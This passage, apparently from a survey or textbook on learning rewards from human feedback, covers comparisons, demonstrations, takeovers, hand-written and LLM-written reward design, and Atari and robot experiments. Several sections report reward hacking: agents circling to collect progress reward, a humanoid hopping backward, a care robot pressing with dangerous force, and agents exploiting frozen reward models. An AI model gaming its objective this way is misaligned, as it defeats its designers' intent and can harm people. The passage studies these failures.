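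Fifteen people answered questions of both kinds in two simulated tasks, and twelve did so with the real arm. For each task, each person received 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the new questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the resulting behaviour. The ease of a comparison therefore depends heavily on which pair the program shows. Close pairs are useful for measuring small differences in quality, but a program that is still estimating what someone wants can learn more from a pair with a large, relevant difference.

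Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations first is best, given this way of choosing questions and their model of the demonstrator. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is collected, but collecting it early also lets the program choose better questions.

### When people don't want a copy of themselves

Even skilled demonstrators may not show what they want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that participants tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. Participants preferred the style they believed was their own, but they tended to drive more aggressively than that.

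A car that copied such a driver perfectly would still drive in a way the driver disliked as a passenger. Comparisons avoid this problem because people judge the car's behaviour directly. This is a reason to prefer comparisons, separate from how consistently people answer.

### Taking over when the robot needs it

In most recent robot studies, people don't label the robot's actions after the fact. In human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), a person watches the robot, takes control when it is about to fail, and hands control back after correcting it. The program adds the person's actions to the training data. The data still come from situations the robot reached, but the person can see the effect of each correction.

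Switching control mid-movement takes some care. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that lets the operator of a robot hand go back to any point in the last five seconds. A display helps the operator match the robot's pose, and the hand's commands then shift from the robot's to the operator's over two seconds. The interface also affects how consistent operators are. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that, in one task, a smoother interface cut grasp failures by 87.5% compared with ordinary remote control and narrowed the gap in completion time between operators from 18.0 to 5.6 seconds.

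The strongest results come from *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), which compared takeovers with extra demonstrations on eight tasks, including packing books and making popcorn. The initial policies succeeded 25.6% of the time on average. Adding 100 demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, while adding 100 runs with takeovers, collected over four rounds, raised it to 93.9%. In a simulated task with a fridge, extra demonstrations reduced success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while takeovers raised it to 90.0%.

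Laskey and colleagues found the opposite. The person's control over the robot may explain the difference, but Ai and colleagues also used newer models and more rounds, and they did not test labels given after the fact. In Ai and colleagues' two simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene, but a motion planner made the corrections.

As the policies improved, the time under human control per run fell by 72% between the first and fourth rounds. Three operators with different levels of experience also needed to intervene less over three rounds of a mug-hanging task. Their cumulative share of time in control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another, and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The operators had to watch throughout, and these figures exclude that time.

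*Recova* (2026) reports a similar decline for a robot that draws mahjong tiles. People took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations running at once, people were in control for 11% of the combined station time.

Takeovers don't make novices into experts. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, compared full takeovers with a method that blends the person's command with the robot's:

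action = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The robot's share, α, grows when the two commands agree and the situation is familiar, and shrinks when the person pushes harder. With data from two of the researchers, blending led to 50% success at scooping almonds and 70% at putting a can in a cupboard, compared with 15% and 40% for full takeovers.

Fourteen novices then tried both methods. They finished sooner with blending, but it was unclear whether the workload differed. Their data improved the policies much less than the researchers' data had. On the almond task, training on the novices' full takeovers reduced success to 0%. The novices also used a different control device from the researchers, so the weaker results may not be due only to lack of skill.

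### Asking only when unsure

A robot can monitor itself and request help, so that people don't have to watch it. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) makes several predictions for each situation by randomly switching off parts of the network, and asks the expert only where the predictions disagree most. In a simulated running task, it matched DAgger's performance with 10% of the labels. In a car racing game with 20% of the labels, every training run produced a policy that completed a lap, compared with 40% of runs when the program chose situations at random.

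The method fails when the predictions agree on a wrong move, because the program then never queries the expert about it. With a human expert, labelling isolated situations could also bring back the problem Laskey and colleagues found, because the person again doesn't see the effect of each label.

In other systems, the robot requests a takeover instead of a label. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the timing of the request matters. If the expert takes over too early, much of the new data covers what the robot can already do, while if the expert takes over too late, the data begin after the mistake and may miss the behaviour that would have prevented it. In a simulated drawer task, with the same number of expert actions, success after training was 42% with immediate takeover and 78% with takeover at step 80.

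Their program monitors the robot's internal signals and requests help when they differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. It then uses the expert's first moves to adjust when it asks for help. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the program asks earlier next time. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, it asks later. This method had the highest success rate in 13 of 15 simulated settings and also did best at plugging in a cable with a real robot.

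In the simulations, a program acted as the expert, and a rule that intervened only after signs of failure approximated human-gated takeover. This rule did worse than ordinary demonstrations in 12 of the 15 settings. Ai and colleagues found a large advantage for takeovers, but they gave each method the same number of runs, while *TimelyDAgger* equalised the number of expert actions. An attentive person may also step in sooner than the rule did. Whether corrections are more useful than demonstrations thus depends on when the person intervenes and on whether effort is measured in runs, actions or hours of attention.

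## Surveys and user studies of people who write reward functions

A designer who writes a reward function doesn't have to steer the robot or label its moves. But the first version rarely works, so the designer repeatedly trains a policy, watches what it does and revises the function.

For example, the delivery robot's formula gives 0.1 points per cell gained toward the door and deducts 0.5 for each cell of flower bed and 2 for touching a pedestrian. After training, the designer watches a few runs and sees the robot arrive at step 95 instead of step 40, because a slow, clean delivery also scores 4. The designer therefore deducts 0.05 per step and trains again. The robot now arrives sooner, but it tramples a cell of flower bed wherever the way around would take more than 10 extra steps, since 11 steps lose 0.55 points and the cell loses only 0.5. The designer raises the flower-bed penalty and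 trains a third time. Each round takes a full training run, and each change can break something that worked before.

### Rewards for automated driving

People seem to design most reward functions by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% reported using trial and error for their most recent reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on automated cars and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. For eight papers, the researchers described how they had arrived at their reward. In all eight cases, they had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or features until the car drove satisfactorily.

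Only one of the ten papers fully specified the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. These details can decide which behaviour scores highest. For example, if every step deducts reward and a crash ends the run, a car may score higher by crashing early.

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded driving habits as well as outcomes, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 papers were studied in detail, and none of the eight separated these bonuses from the actual goal or discussed whether they could change the best policy. Potential-based bonuses would have guaranteed that the best policy stayed the same. One paper did report that its racing car missed the best line partly because the reward kept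 it in the middle of the track.

### When a crash scores higher than staying parked

Knox and colleagues point out that people who struggle to score a drive consistently can sometimes easily say which of two drives is better. They tested the written rewards on an easy comparison between a car that stays parked and one that sets off and crashes halfway. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

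The delivery robot's revised formula fails the same test. A robot that stays at the start for 100 steps loses 5 points. One that covers 20 cells and then hits a pedestrian, ending the run, scores 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. Under the original formula, both runs scored 0. The deduction for dawdling made the formula more dangerous, and a designer focused on speed could easily have missed this.

A stricter test compares staying parked with attempting a delivery that could end in a crash. A clean delivery in 40 steps now scores 2, while staying parked scores −5. If the robot hits a pedestrian in one delivery out of 1,000, its average score is still almost 2. The deduction for hitting a pedestrian would have to be about 7,000, instead of 2, for staying parked to score equally well.

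For each of the nine driving rewards, the researchers calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same, then compared it with US accident figures. Even under the strictest reward, driving would score higher than staying parked for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. The survey also covers only research papers, so it doesn't show how companies write rewards for cars on public roads.

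Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained car crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

### Driving in circles

A policy can also score well by doing something the designer never intended, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues object that these terms imply the agent is at fault, when it has correctly maximised a flawed formula. In the classic case, the designer rewards progress, and the agent moves in circles to earn reward for the same progress repeatedly, as the simulated cyclist did.

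Knox and colleagues found no loophole this blatant in the driving papers, perhaps because designers work by trial and error and change the formula when they see the car going in circles. Subtler flaws, like the racing car's tendency to stay in the middle of the track, are more likely to survive.

This process also tests the reward only on the policies that the designer trained. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that, in some cases, agents above a certain level of capability behaved very differently and performed much worse on the true goal. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train longer on the final reward than on the versions they tested. A reward could therefore pass every test and still fail in the longer final run. Agents exploit learned rewards too, but a flaw in a hand-written reward is in code that someone can read and correct.

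### How a reward comes to fit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied trial-and-error reward design with a task called Hungry Thirsty. A simulated agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple version gives 1 for each step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

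The researchers trained Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, on 5,196 versions of these four numbers, then changed one setting and retrained it on all of them. In one test, they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, so that a reward ten steps away counted for 11% of its value instead of 90%. The rankings of the rewards before and after the change were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. Over 400,000 training steps, one reward led to about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99.

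Switching to a different algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested four algorithms with 107 expert-written rewards, and the correlations between the algorithms' rankings of the rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Chance differences between training runs also lower these correlations, because each reward had only ten runs per algorithm. But when the researchers repeated some of the most extreme cases many more times, the differences between algorithms remained.

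Designing a reward by trial and error can tie it to one algorithm. The designer tests each version with the same algorithm and keeps the one that trains best, so the reward ends up suited to that algorithm's settings as well as the task. Booth and colleagues speculate that large rewards may prevent an algorithm with a high learning rate from settling on a policy in time. A designer using such an algorithm would end up with small rewards, which might suit another algorithm badly. Comparing the two algorithms on this reward would then underrate the second. The researchers recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn.

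### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could for Hungry Thirsty. Participants chose the four reward values, the algorithm and its settings. Those whose agents ranked in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

For 16 of the 30 people (53%), the best policy under their final reward did not solve the task in every layout of the grid. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were in opposite corners. The plain reward would have been correct in every layout, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties of their own. The last 18 participants had a smaller grid because the first 12 had struggled.

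The main cause was that people ranked the four situations by how good they seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This is a sensible ranking, but the learner maximises total reward. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking gets up to 0.3 per step with little risk. An agent that eats gets 1 per step, but only for about ten steps on average before it becomes thirsty again, and then it gets −1 on almost every step of the walk back to the water. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

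In total, 83% of the participants reasoned in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The experiments on regret found that people who compare clips don't simply add up rewards either. A program that learns from comparisons can allow for this by using a different model of how people choose, but a program that takes a written formula literally doesn't allow for it.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 people (68%) fitted their reward too closely to their own algorithm or settings. They counted a person if any reward the person had tried and rejected did clearly better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This condition is fairly easy to meet, since people tried about four rewards on average and even the best reward overall could do worse than a rejected one with one algorithm. In one of the more extreme cases, a participant rejected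 a reward that led to about 138,000 steps without hunger with one of these algorithms and chose one that led to about 1,000.

### One environment at a time

Writing a reward function is hard partly because a single set of weights has to work in every environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. A program then combined these rewards, treating each as evidence about the true reward.

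"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" (Ratner et al., 2018) tested a method in which people write a separate reward for each environment and an algorithm infers a common reward from them. Thirty people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for a grid world, and 60 others did the same for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Everyone also tried the usual method of finding one set of weights that works in all the environments. Working on one environment at a time took 51% less time on average. In new environments, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible was also 70% smaller.

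The benefit was clearest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, so that people had fewer trade-offs to consider at once. When every environment contained every feature, the two methods did about equally well. The participants had an easier job than real designers, because the screen showed them the path the robot should take. They had to find weights that produced this path, but they didn't have to decide what they wanted.

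### Checking a reward against comparisons

Designers can also test a formula against someone's comparisons before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a measure for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, the program works out which run in each pair has the higher return under the formula, and the coefficient summarises how often the two agree. If there are no ties,

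coefficient = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / total number of pairs

The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, with a correction for ties. In an example from the paper, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, more than the parked car's 0, but a person would probably rather leave the car parked. These four options form six pairs. The reward ranks five of them as the person would and one the opposite way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

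Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does adding potential-based bonuses if the runs in each pair start the same way. This is useful because neither change affects the best policy. But the coefficient can only reveal faults that show up in the chosen runs. If no run comes near a pedestrian, a formula with no penalty for hitting one can still score 1.

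In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient. The supposed expert's ranking of 12 runs came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human errors. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't count the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

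Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, next studied people who set the weights themselves. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, tuned a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The reward had eight weights, for features such as progress toward the pad, tilt and engine use. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of clips, of which the participants watched 15.

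After every change of weights, all participants saw the new returns of both clips in each pair, so they could check whether the formula agreed with the expert. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on each person's final reward landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that did not. The first group also reported about 30% less workload.

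These groups are very small. The 20% figure has a standard error of 20 points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. The 63% figure has a standard error of 18 points. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain.

The coefficient also did little to shorten the work. People adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. Here comparisons serve to check a written reward, so someone still has to choose the features and weights, and the expert's 148 comparisons add to that work.

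Muslimani and colleagues also had a program set the eight weights directly from the same comparisons. Agents trained this way landed on the pad 50% of the time with the usual Bradley-Terry method and 70% of the time with a method that maximises a smooth version of the coefficient, although this difference could be due to chance. The second method did about as well as the people who saw the coefficient and significantly better than those who didn't. Comparisons could therefore replace the tuning, but people had still written the eight features. Agents trained on the reward that comes with Lunar Lander, which uses the same features with weights its developers set by hand, succeeded every time. This shows that the features were good enough and that the participants and programs fell short because of the weights they chose.

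### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this work. *Human-level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Eureka, an early system of this kind. Eureka gives a language model a task description and the environment's source code, and the model writes a batch of reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy did best at the task. It then gives the model a summary of how the value of each term in that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

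This amounts to trial and error without a person involved, and it can take many trials. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* reports that on a set of two-handed manipulation tasks, Eureka generated 48 rewards to find one as good as a human-written reward.

Many variants followed, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced a benchmark, BIRD, to compare them under equal conditions. The researchers ran six methods on simulated robot tasks. Most methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the policies trained on the eight rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The language model was evidently no better than the human experts at predicting which reward would work, but it could try eight at once.

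REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other methods performed similarly. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the model, like people, mostly adjusted weights instead of changing the formula's structure.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices from these methods and from their own ideas, and only four clearly helped:

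- Judge each reward by the version of the policy that scored highest on it during training, not by the last version.
- Give the language model a summary of the feedback.
- Rank the rewards by success at the task.
- Keep the last four turns of the conversation in view.

With 30 tests, about one choice could appear to help by chance. Still, the result suggests that the designers of these systems are also poor at predicting what will work. Adding a few simple choices to an existing method produced one that outperformed all six published methods.

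### High scores for strange behaviour

Every environment in BIRD has its own hand-written reference reward. The language model is not given its formula, but on three of the four sets of tasks, most methods use the reference reward to decide which of the model's rewards to keep, so any flaw in it affects the search.

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally. The clips included 67 policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine of these earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of the training, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the nine policies.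 The flaw was therefore in the human-written reference reward, which a better search could only exploit more effectively.

In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reference rewards for these care tasks include terms for contact force, so their designers had evidently considered it, but the terms and weights they chose did not rule this out.

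The ratings came from two people who helped to design the study, so they are weak evidence for general claims about what looks natural. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.54 for naturalness, compared with 0.83 for completion. For the humanoid, however, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and most people would agree that hopping backward is not a normal way to walk.

Some failures are also hard to see. The raters' judgments of completion correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at 0.36 on the care tasks, where success depends on contact and force. A supervisor comparing two clips of the robot scratching an arm might also fail to notice the dangerous one. Written rewards have an advantage over video comparisons here, because a formula can include a force that no camera shows.

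Some of the automated methods never use the reference reward and instead have a model that can interpret images rate the clips against a written task description. On the best policies, the model's ratings were off by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome, and it took a person to notice the camera problem.

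Automation therefore removes most of the coding and the dozens of adjustments that the Lunar Lander participants made by hand, but it still needs a stated goal, whether as a score, a task description or a judge's instructions. Booth and colleagues' participants were given a precise goal from the start, and more than half of them still wrote a reward that didn't match it. A language model might have prevented that mistake, since a program can check a reward against a known goal. With the humanoid and the scratching robot, the problem was in the written goals, which left out how a person would want the task done.

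## Training experiments in games and simulated robots

The humanoid robot that hopped backward scored well because its hand-written reward didn't require a normal walk. A person comparing two clips could have rejected the hopping without writing a formula. Christiano and colleagues tested whether such choices are enough to train a neural network from scratch. They used simulated robots and Atari games that already had a reward formula or a score, but hid this true reward from the agent. They used it to measure the results and to build a simulated judge, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.

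### Training on clips

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's runs and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the person's answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. The person pressed a key for "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". Questions became less frequent as training went on.

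The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and the program averages their scores. To choose which pairs of clips to have compared, it draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the networks' predictions differ most. It keeps a pair if the networks give one clip a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of being preferred, but probably not if all three give it 90%. This method is crude, and choosing pairs at random worked better in some tasks.

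The contractors who answered the questions knew nothing about the algorithm, but their instructions contained much of what a reward formula would, without the weights. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and the height of the robot's centre was the tiebreaker. The instructions also told people to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which means judging a clip by its summed reward rather than by regret.

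### Robots, games and a backflip

On eight simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons to train agents that did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Each comparison took three to five seconds, for a total of about 35 to 60 minutes. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. They were more useful than simulated answers only for Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright robot. With 1,400 simulated answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward made learning easier by also giving credit for behaviour that usually comes before success.

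The results from human answers are less certain than those from simulated answers. Each human result comes from a single training run, while each simulated result is an average of five. One of the researchers also supplied the human answers for two of the eight tasks.

On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated ones. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched those trained on the game score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never matched them. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

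In Enduro, a driving game, an agent trained on human preferences did better than one trained on the game's score with the same algorithm. An agent has to overtake other cars, which it rarely manages by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from. The labellers rewarded any progress toward overtaking, which had the same effect as reward shaping but didn't require anyone to write a formula.

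The researchers also trained behaviour that had no reward formula. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers answered themselves in less than an hour. The interface allowed four answers per comparison, so 900 comparisons carry at most 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes, about two sentences of plain text. The program discarded every "can't tell", so the reward model could use at most about 1,430 bits.

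This small amount of information was enough because people only had to judge which attempts looked more like a backflip, while the agent discovered the joint movements by trial and error in the simulator. A demonstration would have had to supply those movements, and few people could control a one-legged robot well enough to make it do a backflip.

### What the ablations tested

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. These tests, called ablations, all used the simulated judge, with 700 answers per robot task and about 5,500 per game.

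In the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips worked much worse, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. The researchers chose the clip length by timing how long people took to judge clips. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, while for longer clips the judging time grew in proportion to the length. They aimed for the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held.

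When the researchers tested scores against comparisons, training on comparisons worked clearly better for the robots but not for the games. Each score was the exact total reward of a clip. The scores therefore contained strictly more information than the comparisons, since two totals are enough to work out which clip has the higher reward. Scores probably did worse for the robots because the rewards varied greatly in size, which makes exact totals hard for a network to predict. This was probably less of a problem in the Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign.

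The test therefore exposed a problem with fitting a network to raw scores, which a different training method might solve. It did not show a difference in how consistently people answer. The researchers report only their impression of that difference, which they limit to "some domains" in the introduction.

Collecting all the human comparisons at the start of training worked badly, because a better agent reaches situations that the early clips didn't contain, and the reward model has to extrapolate to them. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same volley went on indefinitely. DAgger collects labels on the learner's own runs for a similar reason.

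### Demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined pairwise preferences with expert demonstrations. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine rounds of each game. The agent first learned to copy these demonstrations, then trained on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons from a simulated judge. One version also generated comparisons automatically by treating any clip of the expert as better than a clip of the early agent.

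The table shows average scores. The "both" column includes the extra comparisons, and the last column shows the same algorithm trained on the demonstrations and the true game score.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons alone | Both | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
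| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more answers | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Copying the demonstrations alone did worse than combining them with comparisons in at least seven of the nine games. The main exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons badly hurt performance unless the program also generated extra comparisons itself.

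Demonstrations helped most in games where points are hard to score by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained without demonstrations scores no points in most pairs of clips, so the judge can only rate the clips as equal. In Q*bert, an agent trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played worse than the agent could learn to play.

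In the study by Ibarz and colleagues, labellers made about 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours. The researchers estimate that comparisons supply only a few hundred bits per hour. This fits the labellers' error rate of 5% to 10%, at which 750 comparisons carry at most about 400 to 540 bits. The demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes to record. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, although it required a person who could play well.

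Training on the true score beat training on both demonstrations and comparisons in seven games, but it used far more feedback. The comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.7%. In Seaquest, where the player shoots enemies and rescues divers, the comparisons also didn't show how much more a rescue is worth than a hit.

Scores also depended on the learning algorithm. Agents trained with the algorithm from the 2017 experiments and 5,500 comparisons scored about 10,000 in Beamrider, compared with 3,000 here, and 0 in Enduro, compared with 1,600 here. Booth and colleagues found that results with hand-written rewards also depended on the algorithm. A ranking of feedback types based on one algorithm may therefore not hold for another.

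### When labellers try to help

Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the simulated judge with human contractors. The human answers worked better in Beamrider, about equally well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Random mistakes explain only part of this gap. When the researchers added mistakes at the human rate to the simulated answers, performance hardly fell in most games, although it did in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest of the gap came from labellers rewarding what they thought would lead to success. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which does not lower the game score, and the agent became passive.

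The same habit had helped in Enduro. People who compare clips can therefore make the mistake that designers make with intermediate rewards. Greater consistency would not prevent it, because a labeller can consistently prefer the clip with more hits.

### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model could replace the judge. They took the model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better than ordinary training in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly.

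The learned rewards matched the true ones fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, so the reward model could give points slightly too early or too late. If the delivery robot's reward model gave points for the last few steps before the door as well as for the delivery, the robot could repeat those steps and never hand over the parcel.

These reward models had learned from a judge that made no errors, so accurate answers alone don't prevent exploitation. Continuing to question the judge during training did prevent it, because the odd behaviour appeared in new clips, the judge rejected it, and the reward model changed. The researchers saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, although scores sometimes dropped for a while in ordinary training too, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Continued questioning requires someone to stay available throughout training,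 as DAgger does, and it fails if the problem doesn't show in a clip of less than two seconds.

### Ratings, corrections and descriptions

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that error-free comparisons between all possible runs narrow down the reward further than demonstrations or corrections do, because a comparison can involve runs with different starting points. Nobody can collect all those comparisons, so experiments are needed to find out which signal works best with a limited amount of feedback.

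*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested six signals in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. A program generated 10,000 items of each kind from the true reward and from well-trained agents. Besides ratings and comparisons, it produced four other signals:

- Demonstrations showed a trained agent at work, and the reward model learned to prefer them to random behaviour.
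- Corrections replaced a clip with a better one from the same starting point.
- Descriptions gave a score to a group of similar situations and moves.
- Descriptive preferences compared two such groups.

Other signals matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, but demonstrations were best in a swimming task. When the researchers added noise, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those learned from descriptions.

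Descriptions unsurprisingly did well, since scoring 10,000 small groups of situations is close to writing a dense reward. A person would find this scoring hard, because each group is an average of many situations and can't be watched. The same number of items can also take very different amounts of effort. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take about 11 hours, while 10,000 corrections would require an expert to redo 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps. The study shows that comparisons have no special advantage for the learning algorithm, but not which signal makes the best use of a person's time.

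It also found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted the agent's performance. Rewards that correlated weakly with the true reward still produced nearly expert behaviour in a simulated humanoid, while strongly correlated rewards led to mediocre results for the four-legged Ant. Testing a signal therefore requires training an agent with it, not just measuring how well it recovers the true reward.

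Ratings did better still in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, which introduced a method called R4. R4 uses only the order of the ratings instead of predicting the numbers, which avoids the problem that raw scores caused in the 2017 experiments. The paper tested R4 on six simulated control tasks against three comparison-based methods and an older rating method, all with the same number of simulated answers. R4 led to higher final returns than all of them in four tasks and learned faster than all of them in three. A person would also have had to watch only half as many clips as with the comparison-based methods.

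R4 also used its own method for choosing clips and timing questions, so the advantage may not come from ratings alone. The simulated ratings contained no errors, and the program adjusted the rating classes as the agent improved. But agents trained on ratings from the paper's eight participants did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings, even though the number of classes ranged from 4 to 12. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study had no group that compared pairs, but the paper cites an experiment by White and others in which people found rating less demanding than comparing.

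### How few states need a reward

In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied how many states, or situations, need a reward label. They gave a program recorded runs without rewards and let it reveal the true reward in only some states, counting the reward in all others as zero. In a small tree-shaped world, revealing rewards in the best choice of 10% of the states led to a return of about 17.1, close to the 17.7 possible with 90%. Revealing them in a random 10% led to a return of only 5.7.

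The best choices included the goal and points along good routes, then nearby states from which the agent could recover after a slip, and dangerous states early on. For the delivery robot, these would be the door, the corners on the way to it, the streets beside the route and the edge of the canal. However, finding the best set meant testing many candidates against the true reward, which a designer with few labels can't do. Simple rules for choosing states worked less well, and none was best everywhere. In the tree-shaped world, the best rule reached a return of only 8.0 with 10% of the states.

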